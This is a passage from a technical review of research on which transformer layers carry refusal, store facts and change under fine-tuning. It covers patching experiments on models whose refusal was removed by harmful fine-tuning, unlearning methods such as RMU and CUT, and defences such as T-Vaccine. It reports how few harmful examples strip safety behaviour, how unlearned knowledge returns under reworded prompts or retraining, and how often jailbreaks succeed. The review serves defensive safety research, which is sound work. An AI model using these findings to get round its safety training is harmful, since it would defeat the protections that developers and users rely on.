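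2. At layer 15, they replace the damaged model's hidden states for the whole prompt with those of the healthy model.
3. The damaged model's remaining layers, still with their altered weights, process these states and produce the next token.
4. The experimenters add this token to both models' text, copy across the healthy model's layer 15 state for it, and continue in the same way until the answer is complete.
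5. They check whether the answer is fluent and contains a refusal phrase near the start.

Researchers then repeat the whole procedure at other layers. Lee and colleagues tested eight layers per model in their main comparison and scored each on 40 harmful prompts.

After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B no longer refused. In a more detailed run with 100 prompts, copying in the healthy model's state at layer 12, known as patching, raised the refusal rate to at most 5%. Patching at layer 15 raised it to 77–91%, and at layer 18 to 90–93%, close to the healthy model's usual rate. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer where patching restores at least half the refusal rate obtained by patching at the last layer.

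The damaged model still does not refuse when a healthy state is patched in at layer 12 and damaged layers 13 to 31 process it, but it does refuse when the patch is at layer 15 and only damaged layers 16 to 31 follow. Some of the important damage must therefore be in layers 13 to 15. There may be more in layers 0 to 12, which this test cannot rule out because both patches also replace those layers' contributions.

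Copying hidden states into a model might also produce refusals simply by disrupting its processing. To rule this out, the team copied states that the healthy model had produced for other prompts. States from harmless prompts never brought the refusal rate above 10%. States from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals at layer 18 and nearly all of them at layer 27. So the information that restores refusals seems partly specific to the request in the middle layers, but by layer 27 the state for one harmful request works about as well as the state for another.

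The next table shows the transition depths that Lee and colleagues used for each model after 100 harmful examples. Layer numbering starts at 0, so a transition at layer 17 covers 18 layers. Tulu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 with different post-training, and Yi 1.5 comes from the Chinese company 01.AI.

| Model | Transition depth | Layers up to and including it | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
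| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 15 | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 16 | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 20 | 21 of 40 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31 | 32 of 48 | 67% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 39 | 40 of 48 | 83% |

These depths are approximate because the team skipped two to four layers between measurements. In the separate, more detailed Llama run, the transition was at layer 15 instead of 17. Still, the transitions in the two OLMo models are close to those in the Llama models, so a transition near the halfway point is not specific to Llama. Qwen's transition is later, and Yi's is well past the middle.

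The layer where the transition occurs also depends on the attack. In Llama, it was layer 12 after five harmful examples and around layer 17 after 100. In all six models, it was deeper after 100 examples than after the smallest number that had removed refusal. A transition measured in one model after one attack therefore cannot be treated as a fixed location for refusal.

Lee and colleagues also tested four healthy models by removing the refusal direction from their hidden states. Removing it at every layer cut the refusal rate from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Removing it at the final layer alone also eliminated refusal, so refusal depends on that layer too, even in models with a transition near the middle. This makes sense because the signal has to reach the end of the network to affect the first word of the answer.

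The last layer to contribute to the refusal direction came after the transition depth in two of the four models and before it in the other two, so the transition depth also does not mark where a healthy model finishes producing this signal. Restoring refusal sometimes takes more than a single direction. In Llama and Yi, copying only the main direction in which the healthy and damaged states differed recovered at most 39% of the effect of copying the whole state, compared with at least 89% in OLMo 2 13B.

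### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Harmful fine-tuning can remove refusal and leave recognition largely intact. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied a case where this seems to happen without harmful training data. They trained two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25%, up from 13%.

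Zhu and colleagues measured how much training had changed each layer's hidden states on harmful prompts, then divided this by the change on harmless prompts. A ratio above 1 means training changed the hidden states more on harmful prompts. In the smaller model, which has 36 layers, the ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 and reached 2.27 at layer 23. In the larger model, which has 28 layers, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19. They call these the safety-decision layers, which lie about 54 to 75% of the way through the network. This is later than the Llama layers Li and colleagues identified, but in the same region as the transition in Qwen2.5 14B.

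The team also fitted two probes at each layer. One predicted whether a request was harmful, and it remained about 98% accurate after the training. The other predicted whether the model would refuse. Before the training, this probe was more accurate in the safety-decision layers than always guessing the more common outcome, but afterwards it was no more accurate than that at any layer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harm but no longer act on it.

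This claim is too strong, since the models still left 75 to 80% of the harmful requests unfulfilled. The two probes add to the evidence that recognition and refusal are separate, but they are weaker evidence of where the decision takes place. The refusal probe failed at every layer after training, so its failure does not distinguish layers 20 to 26 from the rest. Those layers stand out because of the ratio, which measures how much the hidden states changed, not whether the change affected refusal. The team also do not identify a separate group of layers for perceiving harm.

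Their other results are mixed. In the larger model, training moved the hidden states in all five safety-decision layers away from refusal. In the smaller one, some layers moved towards refusal and others away, and the average change was close to zero. The problem itself, a loss of safety without a loss of reasoning, did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model or in similarly small models from Google and Mistral. It would be risky to assume that harmful fine-tuning affects the same layers.

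### Which propositions this evidence supports

These experiments mainly support the second of the five propositions, that refusal depends on the early and middle layers. The evidence is strongest for the middle layers. In the Llama and OLMo models, a healthy hidden state from around halfway can restore refusal even when all the later layers remain damaged. The hybrid Llama model shows that later layers with normal chat training cannot produce a refusal without the right input. The evidence for the earliest layers is weaker, because disabling them disrupts everything that follows. The proposition also needs qualifying, because late layers are necessary too and the transition in some models comes well after the middle.

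None of the experiments measured the accuracy of harmful answers or what each layer learns while a defence is running, so they don't show where models store harmful knowledge or where suppression fails.

Lockstep patching shows that replacing the damaged state by about halfway through the model can restore refusal. This is only indirect evidence that harmful fine-tuning acts mainly on the early and middle layers, because an attack may also succeed in layers other than those where a repair works. Lee and colleagues found that attacks could still succeed when they froze the early and middle layers.

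## Where harmful knowledge itself is stored

The experiments on refusal do not establish the third proposition, that the early and middle layers store harmful knowledge. The best evidence comes from ordinary facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Models seem to recall these mainly in early-to-middle feed-forward blocks. Harmful facts may well work the same way, but there is little direct evidence. Attempts to remove hazardous knowledge have not settled the question either, because they often leave the knowledge in the model.

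### Feed-forward blocks as memories

The usual account of how a transformer stores facts comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They pointed out that a feed-forward block's calculation is almost the same as looking something up in a table. The block has two weight matrices. If we call each row of the first a key, kᵢ, and each row of the second a value, vᵢ, then for an input vector x the block's output is

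FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

The product x·kᵢ is large when the input x matches the key kᵢ, and the function f typically turns negative products into zero. The output of f, called a coefficient, sets how much of the value vᵢ the block adds to the residual stream. For example, one key might match text about door locks, and its value might raise the score of "wrench".

Geva and colleagues tested this account on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten keys from each layer and found the 25 pieces of training text that produced the largest coefficients for each key. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. In the first nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as texts ending in the same word. Patterns of meaning, such as texts about television shows, were more common in the last seven layers.

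Geva and colleagues also converted each value into a prediction of the next word, using the matrix that the model applies to its final hidden state. In the first ten layers, a value's top word almost never matched the word that followed the key's best-matching text. From the eleventh layer on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times better than chance. They suggest that early layers may represent information in a different format, which the output matrix cannot decode.

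A fact may not correspond to a single key and value. A typical input activated 10 to 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. The key-value account is also still an interpretation, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as one.

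### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers:

1. The experimenters give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its hidden states. The model predicts "Seattle".
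2. They run the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the saved hidden state of one token at one layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points at layer 15, about a third of the way through the network. Most of this effect came from feed-forward blocks. Restoring their contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring hidden states near the end of the network also had a strong effect at the prompt's last token, where attention was more important.

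Meng and colleagues conclude that middle feed-forward blocks retrieve facts about a subject while processing its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Since a hidden state includes everything earlier layers have added, they also checked whether the earliest layers could be retrieving the facts. They fixed the feed-forward outputs for the subject's last token at their values from the noisy run and restored the hidden states again. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, so their influence had depended on feed-forward blocks in higher layers.

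*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found it in four more models, two of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the feed-forward blocks that mattered most for the subject's last token were in the early-to-middle layers.

Tracing shows where recall happens, which is not quite the same as where the weights hold the fact. To test storage, Meng and colleagues rewrote facts by changing one feed-forward matrix W into a new matrix Ŵ that satisfies

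Ŵk\* = v\*

Here k\* is the key that the model computes for the subject, such as the Space Needle, and v\* is a value that makes the model predict a new answer, such as Paris. In a test on 7,500 facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one in every case, and did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. Edits carried over to rephrased prompts best when made around the 18th layer, close to the layers that tracing had identified.

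This shows that a middle layer can store a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues themselves conjecture that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could store a given fact equally well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where tracing locates facts and where editing works.

### Harmful words and harmful facts

Meng and colleagues traced harmless facts. Models probably store simple hazardous facts in much the same way, because they learn both kinds from text by the same process, and the two kinds overlap. But dangerous know-how often consists of a long procedure, including what to do when a step fails. Causal tracing deals with facts that fit in one sentence and have a clear subject, and Meng and colleagues did not study other kinds of knowledge, such as logical or numerical.

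Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, tried to trace harmful content directly. They took 2,000 examples of harmful words and calculated how strongly each part of GPT-J's feed-forward blocks promoted each word:

ΔPᵢ(w) = (mᵢvᵢ)·e(w)

In this formula, mᵢ is the coefficient of value vᵢ, and e(w) is the vector for the word w. The score of the strongest single value rose sharply in layers 5 to 8 (numbered from 1, as in the paper). After layer 22, the most negative score fell steeply, which suggests that some late values suppress these words. When the team measured each block's total contribution instead, layers 1 and 2 stood out, and layers 3 to 18 contributed fairly evenly. Both results point to the early part of the network, but to different layers within it.

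The method also assumes that values in early layers can be read as words, but Geva and colleagues found almost no agreement in those layers between values and the words that followed. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a comparison with randomly selected feed-forward updates, not with harmless words. If a harmless word produced the same curve as "counterfeit", the result would be about how GPT-J produces words in general.

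Harmful words are a poor measure of harmful knowledge. A model can write "counterfeit" without containing the knowledge needed to make a convincing fake banknote, and useful instructions for making one would consist mostly of ordinary words such as "paper" and "ink".

The results of SafeLLM, the paper's defence, illustrate the difference. SafeLLM edits the feed-forward layers that contribute most to a harmful word to make the model less likely to produce it. In one answer, the probability of "counterfeit" fell from 0.35 to about six in a billion. Jailbreak prompts from one test set succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat 84.1% of the time before the edit and 7.9% of the time after it.

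One of the harmful requests was about poisoning a dog, and the edited model could still explain in detail what the drug in the harmful answer was and how it affected the body. Li, Wu and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that harmless knowledge survives, but it also means that the model kept a fact the harmful answer relied on. They describe the forgetting as irreversible, but they tested it with new prompts, not with further training.

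### Choosing a layer for unlearning

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. Testing it requires a measure of the model's accuracy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides one for hazardous subjects, with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

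The paper also introduces an unlearning method. One version of the paper calls it CUT, but later studies generally use a close variant called RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. At one chosen layer, CUT minimises

L = E‖h(x_f) − (h₀(x_f) + c·u)‖² + α E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

The hidden states h come from the model in training and h₀ from a frozen copy of the original. E is an average over examples. For hazardous text, x_f, the first term pushes the hidden state a distance set by c along a direction u. For ordinary text, x_r, the second term keeps the hidden state where it was, and α sets the balance between the two terms. In CUT, u is the difference between the hidden states for prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". RMU pushes the hidden state towards a random vector instead, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct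 Language Functions* (2026) explains.

CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% and its computer security score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, barely changed (58.5% to 57.0%). Scores fell more on neighbouring subjects. Accuracy on ordinary virology questions, for example, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing.

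Li, Pan and colleagues changed weights only in the feed-forward blocks of a chosen layer and the two before it, on the grounds that these blocks encode a model's knowledge. They chose the layer by trying layers from the third to the last and comparing the results, not by tracing where any hazardous facts were stored.

Later studies often applied RMU to early layers. *REVS* (2024), a paper on removing private data such as email addresses, applied it at layer 7 of Llama 3 8B and changed layers 5 to 7. For the same model, the search in *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) selected layer 3, although most settings either had no effect or badly damaged the model. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, got good results by training only the first six layers, while training every layer severely damaged the model. In those first six layers, feed-forward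 blocks had more effect than attention.

RMU may work better in early layers for reasons other than where the knowledge is stored. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, confirmed that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. When they scaled its push to the length of the hidden state, the method became effective at most layers. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, so a push of fixed size that is large enough at layer 7 may be too small at layer 25.

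Changing an early layer also affects the layers after it. If training scrambles the hidden state for hazardous text at layer 7, the keys in later blocks may no longer match it. The model could then fail to recall a fact stored at layer 20 even though the weights at layer 20 are unchanged. Effective unlearning at an early layer therefore does not show that the layer held the knowledge.

### Removed, or only out of reach

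Li, Pan and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge by training linear probes to pick the right answer to each question from the unlearned models' hidden states. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, which the team take as evidence that their method does more than hide the information. But hidden states contain only what a model has retrieved for a particular prompt, so a fact it fails to retrieve could still be in its weights.

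Further training is a better test of whether the knowledge is gone. When the team applied CUT to Mistral 7B, the base model of Zephyr, and then fine-tuned it, the model recovered its performance on the computer security questions. The paper's main description identifies the fine-tuning text as the harmless collection, which covers topics such as databases and operating systems, but a caption identifies it as the hazardous one. Recovery after harmless training would be strong evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the model, because the new text would have supplied little of it. If the text was hazardous, the model might have learned the material again.

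Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked inside unlearned models to find out what had changed. They made Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using two methods that train the model on its output. They then restored parts of the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time, and calculated a recovery score:

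KRS = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

The error is the difference between the unlearned and original models' next-token scores, so a KRS of 0 means no recovery and 1 means complete recovery. Restoring the original values in the feed-forward blocks had almost no effect at any depth, with a KRS below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised the KRS to at least 0.8, and restoring both coefficients and attention outputs gave a peak above 0.9. The team concludes that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it, mainly through the coefficients in the last layers.

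The results are good evidence that the late layers' values survive, because those values produced nearly the original output once the original coefficients were restored. They are weaker evidence about the early and middle layers. The restored coefficients came from a model that had already recalled the fact, so they may have contained the answer. Restoring the early values alone could also fail because the altered coefficients weighted them wrongly. Finally, the concepts tested were familiar subjects like Harry Potter rather than weapons.

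*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) supports the general conclusion. A model's hidden states before and after unlearning were nearly identical through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that, although the early change was somewhat larger for Chinese. The paper concludes that the encoding of the sensitive knowledge stays largely intact. This is suggestive evidence rather than proof, because very similar hidden states can still differ in ways that matter.

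*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more direct test of six unlearning methods on three models. The methods seemed to work by disrupting the model's focus on keywords in the prompt, and much of the knowledge that seemed lost came back when the prompt emphasised those words. This recovery involved no change to the weights, so the models could not have relearned the facts. When unlearning did more than disrupt the focus on keywords, it tended to damage the model's general abilities.

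Unlearning can thus act at very different depths. Hong and colleagues' methods mainly affected the last layers, whereas RMU acts at whichever layer the experimenter selects. We cannot infer from either depth where the knowledge is stored.

### Models that never saw the material

By contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data had little hazardous knowledge in any layer. They also withstood far more training on the filtered-out topics than safeguards added after training usually do.

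The likely reason is that fine-tuning needs to change much less when the facts are still in the weights. It only has to make the model retrieve them again, and changing a few coefficients may restore access to many facts at once. A filtered model has to learn each fact from the attacker's data. The speed of relearning is therefore a useful test of whether knowledge has been removed, provided that the models, data and training settings are comparable. However, the test cannot show which layers held the knowledge.

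Fine-tuning a chat model on a hundred harmful examples is enough to make it comply with harmful requests on many subjects. Those examples cannot contain the answers to all the requests, so most of the knowledge in the answers must come from the model's original training. During fine-tuning, the model mainly learns to be willing to use that knowledge, and the layers that change need not be the ones that store the facts.

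## How depth affects what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without changing the layers that store its knowledge, so we need separate evidence about which layers it changes. Researchers often look for this evidence in gradients, and describe some layers as easier to optimise than others, which can mean at least three things. A layer's gradient may be large, so that a small change to its weights strongly affects the loss. Its weights may settle after a few training steps. Or it may be possible to reach the training goal by changing only that layer.

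A layer can be easy to optimise in one of these senses and hard in another. If the loss is shaped like a narrow valley with steep sides, the gradient is large, but training can overshoot between the sides and take a long time to settle. The gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes, not how far the loss would fall if training kept changing the same layer. To make a model comply with harmful requests, a late layer may only need to raise the score of "Sure" above that of "I cannot". Training that layer alone might be enough even if its gradient were a quarter the size of an early layer's.

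### How a gradient travels back through the layers

Training software calculates gradients from the output back to the input. If we treat a whole layer as one block, it computes

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(norm(xₗ))

Here norm rescales the hidden state to a standard size, and F stands for the attention and feed-forward calculations. If we add a small vector δ to xₗ, the first term changes by δ and F's output changes by Jδ. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, describes how much each number in F's output changes with each number in xₗ. The next hidden state therefore changes by (I + J)δ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

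If gₗ₊₁ is the gradient for the hidden state xₗ₊₁, the nudge changes the loss by gₗ₊₁·(I + J)δ. The gradient one layer earlier must give the same change when multiplied by δ, so

gₗ = (I + J)ᵀ gₗ₊₁

The ᵀ means the matrix is transposed, with its rows and columns swapped. Repeating this step shows that the gradient at any layer is the gradient at the output multiplied by one such matrix for every layer in between. Because each matrix includes I, the gradient still reaches the first layer when every J is tiny.

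Small changes in the gradient's length compound over this many layers. If each layer lengthens the gradient by 5% on average, it is about 4.3 times as long after 30 layers (1.05³⁰). With an average gain of 2% it is 1.8 times as long, and with an average loss of 5% it shrinks to about a fifth. A fourfold difference between early and late layers can therefore come from very small differences per layer, even if the early layers do nothing special with harmful text.

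### Why late layers can contribute little

The norm step makes J smaller where the hidden state is longer. If xₗ is twice as long, the same nudge changes its direction half as much, so F's response is also about half as strong. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth because every layer adds to the sum. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates that if each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about √L. The next layer's vector is then about half as long as the sum after four layers, when the sum's length is about 2, and a fifth as long after 25 layers, when it is about 5.

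Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, turn this into an upper limit on how much the gradient can grow on its way from the output, y, to the first layer:

‖∂y/∂x₁‖ ≤ Πₗ (1 + A/σₗ + B/σₗ²)

Π multiplies the factors for all the layers together. A and B are constants, and σₗ measures the spread of the numbers in the hidden state at layer l. If A were 0.2 and B negligible, a layer's factor would be 1.10 where σₗ is 2 and 1.04 where it is 5. As σₗ grows, the factor approaches 1, and the layer passes on both the hidden state and the gradient almost unchanged. The derivation assumes that hidden states and weights are independent and normally distributed, which is not true of a trained model. Still, it suggests that the gradient could stay fairly constant through the late layers and grow mostly in the early ones.

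Experiments support the idea that late layers do less. Sun and colleagues removed layers one at a time from models such as Qwen3 8B and Llama 2 13B. For most layers after about the 18th, the removal barely affected MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises after adding a layer's output instead of before, the late layers mattered more than the early ones. The team then trained two small models that differed only in where they normalise, and found the same reversal.

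Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models with 12 to 32 layers and replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%. All 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, but only 18 of the 32 in the deepest were, though the deepest model still predicted text slightly better than the shallowest. In the much deeper networks tested in *LayerRoPE* (2026), the standard design stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. Sun and colleagues' remedy, which scales down each layer's normalised input according to its depth, got worse beyond 96 layers.

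Late layers still matter to a given answer. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The contribution dropped sharply around the middle, then rose again in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed or on the prediction of later tokens, but those layers were as important as earlier ones for predicting the next token. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that late feed-forward blocks supply most of the push towards refusal, since a refusal depends heavily on its opening words.

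### T-Vaccine and the harmful gradient norm

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to decide which layers to protect. Its method, T-Vaccine, modifies Vaccine, an earlier defence that a provider applies during safety training, before any customer's data arrives. Vaccine is based on the assumption that harmful fine-tuning works by making hidden states drift. At each training step, it perturbs the hidden states of every layer in the direction that most raises the loss on safe answers, then trains the model to give those answers anyway. The perturbation has the same form as the one Wang and colleagues applied to weights.

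The team first tested how many layers to perturb in Llama 2 7B, starting from the input. After an attack, the harmful score was lowest, at 14.60%, with about 20 perturbed layers. With all 32, it was 23.75%. They then measured the harmful gradient norm of each layer:

sₗ = ‖∇ₗ L(harmful answers)‖

One team measured the length of the gradient for each layer's hidden states as a model trained on harmful requests with harmful answers. The gradient was longer in the first 20 layers than in the last 10, so the team concluded that its length could identify layers that matter little for safety.

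T-Vaccine turns these norms into probabilities by dividing each sₗ by the sum over all layers. At every step, it draws eight layers at random with these probabilities, perturbs and trains them, and freezes the rest. A layer with a small norm can still be drawn, but less often. T-Vaccine recalculates the norms every 200 steps, using a set of 200 harmful examples.

To test the method, the team fine-tuned the protected model on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The table gives the harmful score (%) for different shares of harmful examples in this data.

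| Safety training | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 40% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.4 | 30.9 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| Vaccine | 9.2 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| T-Vaccine | 4.4 | 15.0 | 30.3 | 48.3 |

T-Vaccine also cut memory use from about 34 to 23 gigabytes, because frozen layers need less memory during training. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, its harmful score was 8.6 points lower than Vaccine's in Gemma 2 2B, but less than a point lower in Qwen2 7B and Vicuna 7B, where Vaccine's score was already below 5%.

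These results are better evidence for perturbing fewer layers than for choosing those layers by gradient norm. Perturbing roughly the first 20 layers gave 14.60%, about the same as T-Vaccine's 14.97%. The preprint does not compare T-Vaccine with a version that draws eight layers with equal probability, a comparison that would show whether using the gradient norms helped.

The scores also vary a lot with settings unrelated to the choice of layers. Raising the perturbation strength from 4 to 5 lowered T-Vaccine's harmful score from 19.76% to 10.56%, but raising it to 6 brought the score back up to 16.57%. These changes are about as large as the gap between Vaccine and T-Vaccine, so repeated runs would be needed to tell how much of that gap is noise. There is also reason for caution about the late layers, because Vaccine perturbs each layer in proportion to its gradient on safe answers. If the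 late layers have small gradients on safe answers too, they receive only small perturbations, and it is unclear why these should do so much damage.

### From a large gradient to important learning

Even a precise measurement of the harmful gradient norm would not show how much a layer learns from harmful data, because the norm is measured on the gradient for hidden states, and training changes weights. A feed-forward block multiplies each stored value by a coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream. For a single token, the gradient for a value is its coefficient times the gradient for the block's output. If the coefficient is zero, that token contributes nothing to the value's gradient, however large the gradient for the hidden state.

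The optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into changes in the weights, weakens the link further. The T-Vaccine experiments used AdamW, which sets a separate step size for every weight, as *IMU-1* (2026) notes. Leaving out some details, each step is

step = −η m/√v

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. If all of a weight's gradients were ten times larger, m and √v would also be ten times larger, so the step would stay the same. How far a weight moves depends more on how consistent its gradients are than on how large they are. A weight with gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 moves further than one with gradients of 10, −10, 10 and −10, which average to zero.

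Harmless data may produce the same pattern across layers. *Mix-LN* (2024) reports gradient norms for a small model at the start of ordinary training. With normalisation before each block, as in most current models, gradients were larger in the early layers than in the later ones. This resembles T-Vaccine's plot, even though the model had had no safety training and was not learning from a harmful dataset.

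Harmful examples can still produce larger gradients overall. *Antibody* (2026), which presents another defence, reports that after ordinary safety training, harmful examples had larger gradients than harmless ones at the start of fine-tuning. We should expect this if the model has learned to give harmful answers a low probability, since the loss on them is then high. But the same matrices multiply the gradient on its way back through the layers, so a larger gradient at the output would raise the whole curve without changing its shape.

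Large gradients also occur with harmless data. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless tasks produced much the same pattern as harmful fine-tuning, with very large gradients for the first tokens of an answer. The comparison was across token positions, not layers.

A better measure of where harmful learning differs from ordinary learning would divide each layer's gradient norm on harmful examples by its gradient norm on harmless examples of similar length and difficulty. Zhu and colleagues calculated a similar ratio from changes in hidden states, and it peaked past the middle of the network, though they used Qwen models and harmless training data.

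### Where fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning often changes the weights most in the late layers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 13B and found that the attention weights moved by about 0.05 in the early layers and more than 0.10 in the last. They suggest that the gradient is strongest at the output and weakens on its way back, but T-Vaccine found the reverse for hidden-state gradients in Llama 2 7B. With an optimiser like AdamW, the late layers' weights could also move further if their gradients were more consistent.

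In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on harmless data such as code, mathematics and general instructions. The weights again changed more in layers nearer the output, but the size of the change correlated most strongly with improved performance in layers about 60% of the way through the network. This correlation does not show that the middle layers caused the improvement.

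Training only some of a network's layers gives more direct evidence, because it tests whether training those layers is enough. *DiaBlo* (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy was 60.67% when only layers 0 to 7 were trained and 58.92% for layers 8 to 15, but fell to 40.47% for layers 16 to 23 and 31.63% for layers 24 to 31. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also found that training only the last fifth of the layers worked poorly, but in their OLMo models, so did training only the first fifth. In the 7-billion-parameter version, training the second fifth gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for training every layer.

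These results may not carry over to refusal. Solving a maths problem takes several steps of calculation, and training only the last few layers leaves little room for them. Changing the opening of an answer from "I cannot" to "Sure" might take much less calculation. Training the late layers could therefore work well for teaching a model to comply, even if it works poorly for teaching arithmetic.

Another approach is to fine-tune the whole model and then restore the original weights in a few layers. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), restoring layers 0 to 3 lowered scores the most in four of five cases, with scores as low as 2.8. Restoring any group of four layers between layers 4 and 27 left scores between 53 and 60. So the early layers may change little and still matter a great deal. But the scores may instead have collapsed because the original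 early layers no longer fit the fine-tuned later ones, not because the model lost what it had learned.

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, used the same approach to test whether the important layers depend on the training data. They fine-tuned each of five models on five harmless datasets, restored small groups of neighbouring layers to their original weights, and ranked the layers by how much the loss rose. The rankings were similar across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87 depending on the model. The layers whose restoration raised the loss most also tended to be those where the hidden states changed most from one layer to the next before fine-tuning. The team conclude that the critical layers depend on the model, not the data.

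In Llama 2 7B Chat, the hidden states changed most between layers 8 and 14. Li and colleagues had identified layers 6 to 14 of the same model as its safety layers. The overlap could mean that safety training, like other fine-tuning, mainly affects the layers that change most easily. If so, researchers who use only harmful data to look for important layers could mistake a general property of the model for one specific to safety.

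### Sensitive to harmful data but hard to protect

T-Vaccine's results suggest that the early layers are sensitive to harmful data, while *Surgery* describes them as the hardest to keep from learning it. It may seem odd that layers with large gradients should be hard to train in the way a defender wants. But the two claims concern different quantities. The harmful gradient norm comes from the loss on harmful examples, which the attack lowers. Suppression depends on the defender's penalty, which has a gradient of its own. When both are part of the same training run, the gradient at layer l is

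hₗ + λrₗ

where hₗ comes from the harmful examples, rₗ from the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose the two pull in opposite directions. If hₗ has a size of 4 in an early layer and 1 in a late one, and λrₗ has a size of 1 in both, the penalty cancels the harmful gradient in the late layer but leaves three quarters of it in the early one. In that case the early layer is hard to protect *because* it is sensitive to harmful data.

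This explanation works only if the penalty's gradient doesn't grow as it passes back through the layers the way the harmful gradient does. Huang and colleagues describe several defences, including that of Rosati and colleagues, that add a term to raise the loss on harmful answers. The gradient of such a term points directly against the harmful gradient and passes back through the same matrices, so both grow by the same factor, and the same λ would cancel the harmful gradient in every layer. *Surgery* penalises a pattern of attention inside the network, so its gradient could change differently from layer to layer. A penalty on attention in layer 20 affects the gradients of layers up to that point but not of later ones, so early layers can receive gradients from more of the penalty than late layers do. It is hard to predict whether these gradients reinforce or cancel one another without measuring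 them.

A penalty can also fail to change the early layers because it is easier to satisfy by changing the later ones. Suppose a defender penalises a high probability for harmful answers, and the last few layers learn to lower the score of "Sure". If the penalty levels off once that probability is low enough, its gradient shrinks in every layer, including early ones that have barely changed. An attacker who trains the model again can still use those early layers.

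## The experiment behind the claim that early layers resist suppression

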